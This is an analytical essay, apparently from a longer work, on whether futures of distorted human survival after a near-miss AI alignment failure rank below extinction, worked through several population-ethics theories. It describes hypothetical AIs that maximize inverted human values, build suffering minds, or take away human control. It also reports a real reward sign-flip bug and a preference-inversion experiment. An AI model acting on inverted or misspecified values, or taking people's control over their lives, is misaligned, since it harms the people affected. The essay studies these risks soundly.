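# When distorted survival is judged worse than extinction, and which ethical assumptions decide it

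## What is being compared when survival is ranked below extinction?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what humans value. Most discussion of how it could fail concerns human extinction, where a very capable AI with an unrelated goal kills everyone, perhaps only because people are in the way. A smaller body of writing concerns the *near miss*, an attempt at alignment that comes close to succeeding but fails in a way that matters. After a near miss, humans or their descendants might live on indefinitely in a damaged or controlled condition, which can be called *distorted survival*. Writers disagree about whether certain futures of this kind would be better or worse than extinction.

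Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that if a person can meet a fate worse than death, a civilization can meet one worse than extinction. They cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and an inability to get out of bed as worse than death. They concede that the patients were judging prospects and had not always experienced these conditions, so they also point to people who have chosen euthanasia.

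The analogy with a patient who prefers death to a feeding tube makes the idea intelligible, but it leaves out a step. The patient compares two ways her own life could go. A civilization's future is not one person's life, so anyone who ranks a future of ten billion people below extinction has to combine ten billion lives into one judgment, and then compare the result with a future in which there is no one for whom things go well or badly.

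### How a near miss differs from indifference

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, gives two examples of a near miss. In the first, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of humanity's utility function V, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes humans prefer. Its builders tell it to maximize V, but a cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory and it maximizes −V instead. Because it represents human values so well, it steers very precisely towards whatever humans would rank last. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix the flipped sign, and independent teams could specify V separately to catch a sign error made by a person.

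In Tomasik's second example, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask the AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI pursues this goal, but its model of a happy mind is slightly off, so the brains it builds are a little abnormal and suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. He expects far less suffering per mind here than in SignFlip, because the AI causes suffering only as a side effect. He had earlier described a similar case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, in which an AI that simulates human lives leaves out detail to save computing power, and the imperfect copies go mad.

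Both cases contrast with an AI that is indifferent to humans. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which kills people for their atoms or to stop them interfering. Its goal doesn't concern minds, so an error in that goal would change which objects it makes but wouldn't make it aim for damaged or tormented minds.

The cosmic-ray example comes from an Alignment Forum entry, *hyperexistential separation*, which bases a design principle on this contrast. The entry defines a "hyperexistential risk" as any AI whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. It argues that most simple goals would only kill us, whereas a fate worse than death requires a system that can pick out particular very bad states, which are a small fraction of the possible ones. It concludes that an early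 system should not contain a full description of human values, especially of what people dislike more than death. Human trainers might, for example, label death and everything worse than death simply as "bad". If the sign were reversed in such a system, it would lack the information needed to find anything worse than paperclips.

Tomasik draws the same idea as a curve. With no alignment research, near-miss risk is about zero, because no one has pointed the AI towards human values. With perfect alignment, it is zero again. The risk peaks somewhere in between. Whether a little more research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak the world is on, and nobody knows which. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (an s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale) gives this as one reason to doubt that alignment work reliably reduces such risks.

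There is some evidence that errors of this kind occur. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an accident at OpenAI in which a code change reversed the sign of the reward that a language model was learning to maximize. That reversal alone would usually have produced gibberish, a wide miss. It became a near miss because the same bug also reversed a penalty that normally keeps the model's text close to natural language. With both reversed, the model produced fluent text with the opposite of the intended sentiment, which the paper calls "maximally bad output".

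An inversion can also occur without a coding error. Reward models score a language model's outputs during training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains. This is evidence that a narrow cause can invert preferences broadly. But the experimenters supplied the harmful data deliberately, so it doesn't show how often this happens by accident, and neither result involves anything that suffers.

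The theoretical case is somewhat stronger, though what it proves is limited. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models a world with finitely many states and a training process which guarantees that the AI's values differ from human values on at most a fraction β of them. If humans regard no state as perfect and β is large enough to allow a wrong value for even one state, some AI could meet this guarantee and still, given enough power to optimize, drive the world to the state humans value least. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two trains and two switches. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0.

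This is a fairly pure near miss, because the trains collide even though three of the four settings are right. But the theorem concerns what could pass the check, not how often training would produce such an AI. It also doesn't rank the worst state against extinction. If the list of possible worlds contained nothing worse than everyone's death, the catastrophe that Cross and colleagues describe would be everyone's death.

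Tomasik doubts that near misses cause more suffering overall than other AI futures. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid the very worst agonies, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate creatures in unbearable pain if that were useful to it. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience and create much less of it than a fully aligned AI would, and so perhaps less suffering. But SignFlip and more realistic scenarios like it could be so terrible that they dominate the comparison even at a very low probability. If the future by default contains a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and SignFlip would create all of it, then any probability of SignFlip above one in a million makes the existence of values opposed to suffering harmful on balance. The millionth is only illustrative, and Tomasik reports no settled opinion on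 either question.

His doubt also affects what "extinction" can mean in this comparison. An AI that kills all humans and then simulates billions of minds in agony has caused extinction in one sense, but it has not left the world empty. To isolate the value of distorted survival, extinction has to mean the painless end of humans and all their descendants, with no new sentient minds left behind. A real AI catastrophe would be messier, so a future judged worse than extinction in this sense may not be worse than what a paperclip maximizer would actually do.

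### From amounts of suffering to a ranking

Ranking a future against extinction requires an *axiology*, a theory of which outcomes are better or worse. Knowing how much suffering the future contains is not enough, because most futures with a lot of suffering also contain a lot else. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) considers whether humanity's continued existence would be good under a range of axiologies. The futures he compares share the actual past, so the comparison does not depend on whether human history has been worth it so far. He treats survival as a gamble that might go well or very badly. The question about distorted survival is narrower because it assumes that survival has gone badly, so someone can think survival is an excellent bet and still rank a particular distorted future below extinction.

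The simplest axiology to start from is the *total view*, on which the outcome with the larger sum of everybody's lifetime welfare is better. *Lifetime welfare* is how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it, measured on a scale where a life above zero is worth living and a life below zero is not. An extra life at +10 improves the world by 10, regardless of how many other people exist. A future with nobody in it sums to zero, so survival ranks below extinction exactly when the lives in it sum to less than zero.

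Many philosophers reject the total view, usually because it implies what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with splendid lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The total view is still a convenient base, because one can write several rival views as corrections to the sum.

The sum includes more than human beings. Mogensen stresses that every being with moral status contributes to the value of the future, including animals and possibly digital minds. He also notes that it is sometimes unclear what counts as "human". In his example, no living human bodies remain, but computers run billions of minds copied from scanned human brains, with psychologies much like ours. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. Similarly, whether the minds in Tomasik's second example amount to *survival* depends on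 whether they count as our descendants, though on the total view their welfare counts either way.

Even if an axiology is correct, it does not follow that anyone may act on its rankings. Getting from "extinction would be the better outcome" to "someone may bring it about" requires a further premise, such as consequentialism, the doctrine that only the value of outcomes determines what one ought to do. Mogensen assumes only that the value of outcomes has some bearing on what one ought to do. A person can consistently hold that a future of endless torment is worse than extinction and that killing everyone to prevent it would be wrong, because people have a right not to be killed, or because no one has the authority to make that choice for them. This is easier to see with the hospital patients, since a patient who rates a condition as worse than death has not thereby authorized anyone to kill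 her.

It is easy to slide from one claim to the other because the same label often covers both. Mogensen points out in a footnote that negative utilitarianism can be a theory of value, on which the outcome with less suffering is better, or a theory of right action, on which the right act is whichever one minimizes suffering. A ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself prescribe an act, but it can still guide conduct in milder ways, for instance by helping engineers decide which failures to guard against hardest, as in *hyperexistential separation*.

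### Three futures and a formula

Three hypothetical futures illustrate the comparison. Each contains 10 billion lives, and each life has an amount of happiness, h, and an amount of suffering, s.

In *torment*, there is no happiness and suffering is 100, which makes it similar to SignFlip but smaller in scale. *Impaired lives* is closer to MisconfiguredMinds because people have real happiness (60) but almost as much suffering (50). In *contented dependence*, the AI looks after people well, with happiness at 45 and suffering at only 5, but they have lost all control over their own lives and over the future. Measuring only happiness and suffering leaves out that loss.

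Survival ranks below extinction when

N × (h − w·s − c − a) < −X

The left side is the value of the surviving population, and the right side is the value of extinction. N is the number of lives. The suffering weight, w, is the number of units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering. The critical level, c, is the lifetime welfare at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. The harm per life of having lost control is a, and X is how bad extinction is in itself, apart from the absence of the N lives.

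With w = 1 and with c, a and X at zero, the formula reduces to the total view:

| Future | h | s | Value per life | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torment | 0 | 100 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Impaired lives | 60 | 50 | +10 | +100 |
| Contented dependence | 45 | 5 | +40 | +400 |

With these figures, only torment ranks below extinction. The formula and its figures are illustrations, since no one has measured a life in these units, and different numbers for impaired lives could easily have put that outcome on the other side of zero. Keeping the figures fixed while the ethical premises change lets us trace any change of verdict to the premises.

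The population figure is modest. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, and Tomasik observes that an AI told to create as many happy creatures as possible might favor ones that take fewer resources to simulate. A cow has about 3 billion neurons to a human's 85 billion, so perhaps 28 cows could be simulated with the resources needed for one person. When X is zero, N changes the size of the total but not its sign, so it doesn't affect whether a future is better or worse than extinction. When X is above zero, N matters a great deal. Dividing both sides by N shows that the average life has to fall below −X/N for the future to be worse than extinction, and this threshold approaches zero as the population grows.

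There is a second version of impaired lives because an average can hide large differences between people. In this *uneven variant*, 60% of people have a lifetime welfare of +50 and 40% have −50. The average is still +10 and the total +100 billion, but 4 billion people have lives that are bad for them, while nobody does in the even version.

Sotala and Gloor use a cruder measure. A predominantly happy life scores +1, a predominantly unhappy life −1, and never existing 0, so a population in which the unhappy outnumber the happy ranks below extinction. The uneven variant ranks above extinction, with 6 billion happy lives against 4 billion unhappy ones. It would still rank above extinction if the 4 billion were in torment at −100 each, although total welfare would then be 300 billion minus 400 billion, or −100 billion, which is worse than extinction. The head count and the sum can have opposite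 signs because the head count leaves out how far above or below zero each life lies. Conversely, 4 billion lives at +100 and 6 billion at −50 rank below extinction by head count, but their welfare sums to +100 billion.

Most of the dispute over distorted survival is about which values to give the letters. The zero of the scale and the value of c depend on where neutral welfare lies and whether a life must clear some higher bar before it improves the world. The value of w depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. The value of a depends on whether losing control harms people who are content. The relevant idea is domination, which means being subject to a power that one does not control and that can interfere in one's choices, whether or not it does. X depends on how bad extinction is in itself. No letter represents whether additional good lives count in favour of survival,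 because that question determines whether a positive value per life, multiplied by N, is a gain at all. Someone who is unsure of the right ethical theory, or of which future would follow, has a range of values for each letter and needs a way to act on that range.

Impaired lives is only 10 units above the line, so modest changes to several of these premises will move it below. Torment, by contrast, stays negative for any positive w when h is zero, and c and a can only lower it further if neither is negative. Only a large X could put it above extinction.

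Some axiologies do not fit the formula, whatever numbers are used. Sotala and Gloor describe the intuition that nothing can counterbalance torture-level suffering, which no finite w can express. Mogensen discusses a version of the total view that splits welfare into higher and lower goods and consults the lower ones only to break ties. If autonomy is among the higher goods, its loss in contented dependence might outrank any amount of comfort, and then no finite a is large enough. He also discusses the principle of neutrality. On its more plausible reading, a world with extra good lives is neither better than, nor worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without them. The formula cannot represent this, because two totals are always either equal or one is larger. Prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits the worse off a person is, would rank the uneven version of impaired lives lower,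 but the formula gives both versions the same +10.

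## At what level of welfare does a life count as neutral?

The +10 for each life in the impaired lives case depends on where zero is set on the welfare scale. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, compares one person with a welfare of 10 to two people with 5 each, so the totals are equal. If zero is set 10 units lower, everyone's score rises by 10 and the two people have the higher total, 30 to 20. Moving zero can't change how populations of the same size rank, because their totals change by the same amount. But an empty future has a total of zero wherever zero is set, while the total for a future of ten billion people changes by ten billion times the shift.

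Two separate thresholds could lower the value assigned to impaired lives. The *neutral level* is the lifetime welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The *critical level*, c in the formula, is the lifetime welfare a life must exceed to make the world better. Suppose two people both value impaired lives at −10 each. One thinks the figure of +10 was a mismeasurement and that these lives are bad for the people living them. The other agrees that the lives are good, at +10, but thinks a life improves the world only above +20. Both subtract 20 from 10 and reach the same verdict, but better evidence about how the people feel could change only the first person's mind.

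The vocabulary makes the two thresholds easy to confuse. For example, the philosopher Thornley uses the name "Neutral-Level Views" for theories that subtract a positive constant from each person's welfare before adding up the results, and that constant is a critical level in the sense above. *Better than Nothing*, a paper on what makes a life good, bad or neutral, avoids this confusion by using "good life" only for a life that is good for the person and treating its impersonal value as a separate question.

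### Neutral for the person who lives it

Arrhenius considers seven definitions of a neutral life. The first two call a life neutral if adding it leaves the value of a population unchanged (every population on the first definition, an empty one on the second). He rejects both because they treat the threshold for a life being good for its owner as the same as the threshold for it making the world better. It makes sense to ask whether a life that meets the first also meets the second, and a definition shouldn't answer that question in advance.

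On the third definition, a neutral life is as good as a life of complete unconsciousness. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) uses a similar definition, a life as good as one without any experiences. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, would probably agree. But many objective list theorists, who think that things like knowledge or health are good for people whatever they feel, would call a wholly unconscious life bad.

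Many people would instead compare a life with never having lived, and call it neutral if the two are equally good for the person. John Broome objects that if living were better for a person than never living, then never living would have been worse for her, which it couldn't have been, because she wouldn't have existed. Nils Holtug replies that "worse for" doesn't apply to people in worlds where they don't exist, so a person's life can be better for her than non-existence without non-existence being worse for her. Arrhenius thinks Holtug's position is coherent but revises the logic of "better for" quite radically. Philosophers still disagree about whether existence can be better for a person. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) list Melinda Roberts and Matthew Adler among those who think it can, and Parfit and Broome among those who deny this.

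We can say that a life of torment is bad without comparing it to non-existence. Under Arrhenius's preferred definition, a life is neutral if it has the same welfare as a life without any good or bad components. A component is good if the life would go worse without it, with everything else unchanged. Any life that goes better than a neutral one is worth living.

One difficulty is that some components of welfare seem to have no neutral level. A person is either healthy, which is good for her, or unhealthy, which is bad for her. Arrhenius answers that health breaks down into parts that do have a neutral level. A fever is bad for someone, but extra days with a normal body temperature add nothing to the value of her life if the other good and bad things in those days balance out.

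This definition also assumes that being alive is worth nothing by itself. *The Neutrality of Life* defends that assumption with a dilemma. Anyone who thinks life itself is good must accept either that a good human life is worse than some very long life with no pleasure, knowledge or other goods, or that some very short lives containing only suffering are worth living. If the argument works, an AI would not benefit people merely by keeping their bodies alive for a million years.

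The definition does not specify which components of a life are good or bad, so whether a given life is above, at or below neutral still depends on a theory of welfare. The figures for the three futures include only happiness and suffering, which assumes a hedonist theory.

### Worth continuing and worth starting

In his other two definitions, Arrhenius imagines a rational, fully informed person who doesn't know what kind of life she is leading. On one version, a life is neutral if she would be indifferent between living it and not continuing to live. But she might not care about pain that is already over. Suppose the good and bad parts of a life balance exactly, apart from some intense pain in early childhood. An adult who knew that her childhood was over would be indifferent about going on, so the life would count as neutral, even though the bad outweighs the good overall.

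In the second version, the question is whether she would want an extra life of that kind, lived from the beginning. Arrhenius knows of no fatal objection to this test, but he treats it as a way of thinking about hard cases rather than as a definition. The extra life is hard to imagine, and the test may confuse how good a life is for someone with how much it adds to a series of lives.

The two tests can give very different results. If a person's first forty years come to −50 and the rest would come to +20, her life is worth continuing but comes to −30 overall. If the first forty years come to +50 and the rest would come to −20, her whole life would come to +30, but it would be better cut short. The hospital patients who rated a feeding tube as worse than death were judging whether to continue, and could consistently have thought that their lives as a whole had been very good.

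People already alive when a near miss happens are in the same position as the patients, but their descendants are not. Blackorby and colleagues apply their principles to whole lives, so killing someone shortens a life but doesn't change the number of people who ever live. The critical level is therefore subtracted once for each person who ever lives, and for anyone alive today that subtraction is the same whether humanity survives or goes extinct. Suppose an AI kept eight billion existing people alive in a condition that added 10 units to each of their lives, and allowed no births. That would be better than painless extinction by 80 billion units, however high the critical level was. Subtracting c from all 10 billion lives in the three futures is right only if they are all new people, as almost everyone in a lasting future would be.

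### Muzak and potatoes

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, describes two ways in which a life can be barely worth living. Its ecstasies may make its agonies seem just worth enduring, or it may be painless but drab, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes". Impaired lives is much closer to the first kind, with 60 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. A muzak-and-potatoes life with 10 units of happiness and no suffering would also score +10, but only the first score depends on how much happiness is needed to offset a unit of suffering.

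Such a life is hard to imagine accurately. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn’t*, a post on an online forum, argues that readers of Parfit picture a medieval peasant covered in mud, though he said that these lives have nothing bad in them. On this account, people's distaste for the example comes from suffering they have added themselves. That seems at least partly right, but a reader could picture the life correctly and still find it a poor thing to fill a universe with.

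Agreeing on the facts may not settle where the neutral level is either. Mogensen describes a dispute about broiler chickens. One writer points to the birds' blisters and sores from lying in soiled litter and calls their conditions "Dante-esque". Two others note that the birds have ample food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter, and conclude that their lives are worth living. Neither side seems to deny what the other describes. They disagree about how to weigh it, even though people can observe these animals directly.

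### A higher bar for the world

Critical-level utilitarianism replaces the total view's sum of welfare with

value = Σ (uᵢ − c)

where uᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a positive c, and Mogensen cites Broome for the same choice.

A family example shows one attraction of a positive critical level c. A parent can spend some resources on a disabled child, raising the child's lifetime welfare from 0 to 5, or leave the child at 0 and have a second child, whose lifetime welfare will be 6. The parent's own welfare is 6 either way. On the total view, having the second child is better, with a total of 12 against 11, which goes against many people's intuitions. With a critical level of 2, helping the existing child is better, with a total of 7 against 6.

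On this view, c is the same for every population. Blackorby and colleagues support this with an example in which humans have settled a distant planet and lost all contact with Earth. When the colonists compare their options, it seems they shouldn't need to know how many people live on Earth or how well off those people are. If the ranking of options must not depend on anyone who is unaffected, the critical level can't depend on who else exists. The same principle lets us compare distorted survival with extinction without first adding up all of human history.

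With the figures from the three futures, totals in billions come out as follows:

| c | Torment | Impaired lives | Contented dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | +100 | +400 |
| 10 | −1,100 | 0 | +300 |
| 30 | −1,300 | −200 | +100 |
| 40 | −1,400 | −300 | 0 |
| 50 | −1,500 | −400 | −100 |

The impaired lives future ranks below extinction once c exceeds 10, and the contented dependence future does once c exceeds 40. When lives fall below c, a larger population makes a future worse. If c is 30, each extra person in the impaired lives future makes the world worse by 20, so an AI that filled the reachable universe with such people would do enormous harm, even though each of them had a life worth living.

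A positive critical level c also makes the length of lives matter. Mogensen points out that it favors one long life at 10 over two shorter ones at 5, which some philosophers regard as an advantage because it gives weight to longevity. He applies this to a future imagined by Robin Hanson, in which copies of scanned human brains do most of the work and many copies exist only for minutes or hours. Lives that short would probably fall below any critical level worth adopting. For contented dependence, suppose the AI splits each life into ten, perhaps by wiping memories so thoroughly that a new person begins each time. There are now 100 billion lives at +4 instead of 10 billion at +40. The total view values both outcomes at +400 billion. With c at 10, the undivided lives are worth +300 billion and the divided ones −600 billion. So whether such a future ranks below extinction could depend on a question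 about personal identity, which is already hard to answer for ordinary humans.

### What a positive critical level buys

The main argument for a positive c is that it avoids the repugnant conclusion. *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) recommends a critical level above neutrality for this reason. Ten billion people with splendid lives at +100 have a total welfare of 1,000 billion, so on the total view, 1,001 billion people at +1 would be better. If c is 30, the splendid lives are worth 700 billion in total and each life at +1 is worth −29, so no number of lives at +1 would be better.

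But Parfit (2016) observes that critical-level theories still imply a weaker version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the enormous population has lives just above the critical level. With c at 30, a little over 700 billion people at +31 would be better than ten billion at +100. Parfit thinks this is much less repugnant if lives at the critical level are, as Broome supposes, "reasonably good".

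This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to judge distorted survival. A low critical level keeps something close to the original repugnant conclusion. If c is high enough that lives just above it are reasonably good, a fairly comfortable future like contented dependence may well fall below it, and the theory then implies that it would be better if nobody lived there. Arrhenius raises the same objection more generally, arguing that c has to be high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion and low enough not to rule out clearly good lives.

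### What it costs

A positive critical level also leads to what Arrhenius calls the *sadistic conclusion*, that adding people whose lives are bad for them can be better than adding people whose lives are good for them. Blackorby and colleagues work through a case where the critical level c, which is subtracted from each added person's welfare, is 30. Adding one person at −30 contributes −60, while adding four people at +10 contributes four times −20, or −80. Under this theory, adding the one bad life is therefore better than adding the four good ones.

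Arrhenius notes that this holds however many people suffer and however badly, as long as there are enough good lives below the bar on the other side. He calls this the very sadistic conclusion. It is a real possibility in the three futures. With c at 30, torment totals −1,300 billion, and so does a version of impaired lives with 65 billion people. With any more people, impaired lives would rank below torment. A theory meant to guard against futures full of mediocre lives would then rank ten billion people in agony above such a future.

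Raising everyone's welfare can also count as making the future worse. Suppose an AI running impaired lives doubled everyone's welfare from +10 to +20 and tripled the population from 10 to 30 billion. All 30 billion would be equally well off, and better off than anyone was before. But with c at 30, the value of the future would fall from −200 to −300 billion. Arrhenius regards this kind of result as a serious defect, and it's hard to disagree.

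Mogensen argues that even if most wild animals have lives worth living, those lives are probably below any critical level that avoids the repugnant conclusion, so the world would be better without nearly all of them. Blackorby and colleagues have suggested in later work that species with less unified lives should have a lower critical level, down to zero for creatures that live only in the present. But if ants have a critical level of zero, then for any population of flourishing humans, some vast number of ants with lives barely worth living would be better, which brings back the repugnant conclusion. An AI that made huge numbers of very simple minds would raise the same problem.

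Blackorby and colleagues know about the sadistic conclusion and still defend positive critical levels, partly because every alternative sacrifices some desirable property. They prove that, given some basic axioms, any theory that has no negative critical levels and ignores how well off unaffected people are must imply at least one of the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. They also construct theories that avoid both conclusions by taking unaffected people's welfare into account. In one of these, whether the parent in the earlier example should have a second child can depend on whether Euclid had a good life. Using such a theory to compare distorted survival with extinction would require information about people long dead.

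So no critical level does everything its defenders want. Someone who judges contented dependence worse than extinction because its lives fall below a high critical level should be prepared to say that enough such lives would be worse than torment. Most people who find that judgment attractive would probably give it up on hearing this implication.

### Critical ranges

Another response is to replace the single critical level with a range. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) took up a suggestion of Parfit's in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* and described theories that leave some pairs of populations unranked. In the version Arrhenius discusses, the range runs from zero to some positive level. When two populations differ in size, one is better only if it ranks higher at every critical level in the range. If the ranking depends on which level is used, neither is better.

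If the range for c is 0 to 30, torment ranks below extinction at every level in the range, and contented dependence ranks above it at every level. The impaired-lives scenario ranks above extinction at c = 0 but below it at c = 30, so it is neither better nor worse than extinction. If the range is 0 to 50, contented dependence is also neither better nor worse than extinction.

On the range view, a future of impaired lives can be neither better nor worse than extinction without being equally good. If the two were equally good, raising everyone from +10 to +11 would make the future better than extinction. The range view implies that this change improves the future but still leaves it neither better nor worse than extinction. Many people react to mediocre futures in roughly this way, and a small improvement doesn't help them decide whether such a future is better than extinction.

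The range view technically avoids both unwelcome conclusions. It never ranks a mass of drab lives above a smaller population of splendid ones, or bad lives above good ones. But it often doesn't rank them the other way either, and Arrhenius thinks that is nearly as bad. If impaired lives had 100 billion people, it would be far better than torment at c = 0 but worse at c = 30. With the same range of 0 to 30, the view therefore can't rank 100 billion people with lives worth living above ten billion in agony, though this looks like about the easiest comparison in the subject.

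Arrhenius has more sympathy for gaps in the ranking when something besides welfare is at stake. His example is a choice between two populations, one with more welfare and the other with more liberty, where the two values can't be weighed against each other. Contented dependence, where people are doing well but have lost control, might be such a case, though impaired lives are not. If so, the conflict between the two values would explain the gap without a critical range.

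### Attempts to measure the neutral point

All of this assumes that we can tell where zero is. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* reports a pilot study that put the question to 128 respondents in two ways, using a scale of life satisfaction from 0 to 10. On average, they placed the point at which people are "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" with life at 5.3. They placed the point at which people would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3.

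A common way to value a longer life is to multiply the extra years by the person's life satisfaction minus the neutral point. For someone at 5 out of 10, ten more years are worth −3 points if the neutral point is 5.3 and +37 if it is 1.3. A neutral point of 5.3 therefore implies that slightly dissatisfied people are better off dead, which hardly any of them believe.

A likely explanation is that the questions measure different things. The first finds the middle of a satisfaction scale, and people can be dissatisfied with lives that are still good for them. The second is about continuing to live, so a fear of death or a sense of duty to one's children could lower the answer. The value of ten billion future lives depends on whether a whole life is worth starting, which neither question measures.

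The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) includes a larger sample of 1,800 people, 600 each from Brazil, China and the United Kingdom. More respondents reduce random error but can't show which question researchers should ask. According to *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, which is based on interviews with 100 UK residents, researchers who use such answers must also assume that every step on the scale represents the same difference in satisfaction, and that a 6 means the same thing for different people and at different times.

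Health economists face a related question when they value states of health. They usually give full health a value of 1 and being dead a value of 0, then ask, for example, how many years of life someone would give up to avoid a condition. If people would rather die at once than spend the time in that condition, it gets a negative value and counts as "worse than dead". The hospital patients' ratings were a simpler version of the same exercise. This is decent evidence that people recognize a zero and think some conditions fall below it. But the zero applies to states of health, and the comparison is with being dead, so the answers are again about whether life is worth continuing.

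The value of +10 for impaired lives is too small to rely on. The two answers in the pilot study differ by four points out of ten, and an error in the neutral level of just a tenth of the distance from zero to torment would bring impaired lives down to zero. The sign for torment is safe, and the sign for contented dependence is reasonably safe if only happiness and suffering matter.

### Minds whose preferences an AI has shaped

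Probably none of these answers would apply to people whose preferences an AI had shaped. Hanson expects his future to select strongly for minds that accept being short-lived copies. Such minds might be indifferent between living and ending at every level of satisfaction, in which case the question that gave 1.3 for humans would have no useful answer. An AI could also produce people so terrified of death that they would choose to go on living in torment. They would answer zero out of ten, but that wouldn't show that their lives were good.

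Arrhenius considers a mild version of this problem. Evolution may have given humans instincts that make them overvalue another life, and he supposes that a fully informed and rational evaluator could set those instincts aside. It is less clear what the evaluator would set aside in someone whose every preference came from an AI, since there may not be earlier preferences to go back to.

How bad this is depends on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist it is mainly a measurement problem. Pleasure and pain have the same zero whatever people prefer, but detecting them requires a method that doesn't rely on what people have learned to say. On a desire theory, where a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled, the AI can change welfare itself. It could raise people well above neutral by giving them desires that are easy to satisfy, or leave them exactly at neutral by removing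 all their desires, since there would be none to fulfill or frustrate. Desire theorists can avoid this by not counting some of the implanted desires, but they then have to explain why desires that come from evolution and upbringing should count. On an objective list theory, people could be below neutral and never complain, because their lives lack something that belongs in a good life and the AI has made sure that they don't miss it.

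The people in contented dependence would presumably rate their lives highly in a satisfaction survey. Their answers would be good evidence that they were content, but would show that their lives were above neutral only if we already assume that contentment makes a life good whatever its source.

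## How much happiness does it take to outweigh suffering?

Moving the neutral level or the critical level changes the value of every life by the same amount. The suffering weight, w, multiplies instead, so it matters most where there is most suffering. With c, a and X back at zero, a life in any of the three futures is worth h − w·s:

| w | Torment | Impaired lives | Contented dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
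| 1 | −100 | +10 | +40 |
| 1.2 | −120 | 0 | +39 |
| 2 | −200 | −40 | +35 |
| 3 | −300 | −90 | +30 |
| 9 | −900 | −390 | 0 |
| 12 | −1,200 | −540 | −15 |

Here w is the weight given to suffering relative to happiness. Impaired lives rank below extinction once w exceeds 1.2, so counting suffering a quarter more heavily than happiness is enough. Contented dependence ranks below extinction only when w exceeds 9, and torment does at any positive weight.

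Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight. Some other philosophers give suffering a finite extra weight, and others think that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering past some threshold. Negative utilitarians give happiness no weight.

### What counts as a unit

Classical utilitarianism combines the total view with hedonism and sets w at 1. Sotala and Gloor illustrate this symmetry by equating the goodness of a future with 10^20 happy humans with the badness of one with 10^20 miserable humans. The comparison is meaningful only if we know when an amount of happiness equals an amount of suffering.

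One way to settle this is to ask the person who experiences both the happiness and the suffering. Suppose one unit of suffering is the amount she would accept, fully informed, in exchange for one unit of happiness. Then w, the weight on suffering, is 1 within her life by definition, and she would choose an impaired life with 60 units of happiness and 50 of suffering over a blank. Anyone who sets w at 2 overrules her by calling a life bad that she considers worth having.

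Happiness and suffering can also be measured by how intense they feel, without asking what anyone would trade. This leaves open the weight on suffering, w, and people could reasonably give their own suffering a weight above 1.

Mixing up these two methods leads to double counting. Most people would refuse an hour of the worst torture in return for an hour of the best pleasure they can imagine. This may only show that the torture is further from zero than the pleasure, which calls for raising s. If the −100 for torment already includes that judgment, multiplying it by 3 counts it twice. Double counting probably explains some of the appeal of high suffering weights, though some of the survey evidence below suggests it doesn't explain all of it.

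### A finite extra weight

The philosophers Jamie Mayerfeld and Thomas Hurka both hold that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. On views like theirs, how much more it counts is settled by judgments about cases, and nothing in the structure of the theory favors a weight of 1.5 over 3. This is a difficulty for anyone assessing impaired lives, because the verdict changes when suffering is given 1.2 times the weight of happiness.

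The weight need not be constant either. Hurka has suggested that the gap between the badness of pain and the goodness of pleasure grows as they become more intense. If so, we can't evaluate contented dependence just by knowing that it contains 5 units of suffering. Five units of scattered boredom might count as roughly 5. But if they came from one week of agony with a weight of 10, they would count as 50, and the life's total would be −5.

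In distorted survival, an AI might produce experiences outside the range that humans now have. Sotala and Gloor note that future technologies could create states of mind worse than present biology and psychology allow. If so, a weight on suffering that we estimated from headaches and bereavements would be too low.

### Weighting lives instead of moments

So far w has applied to every unit of suffering, including suffering that the same person's happiness makes up for. Another view calculates each person's lifetime welfare without this weight, then gives extra weight only to lives with negative totals. The two kinds of weighting are easy to confuse, but they lead to different conclusions about the uneven variant of impaired lives, in which 60% of people are at +50 and 40% are at −50.

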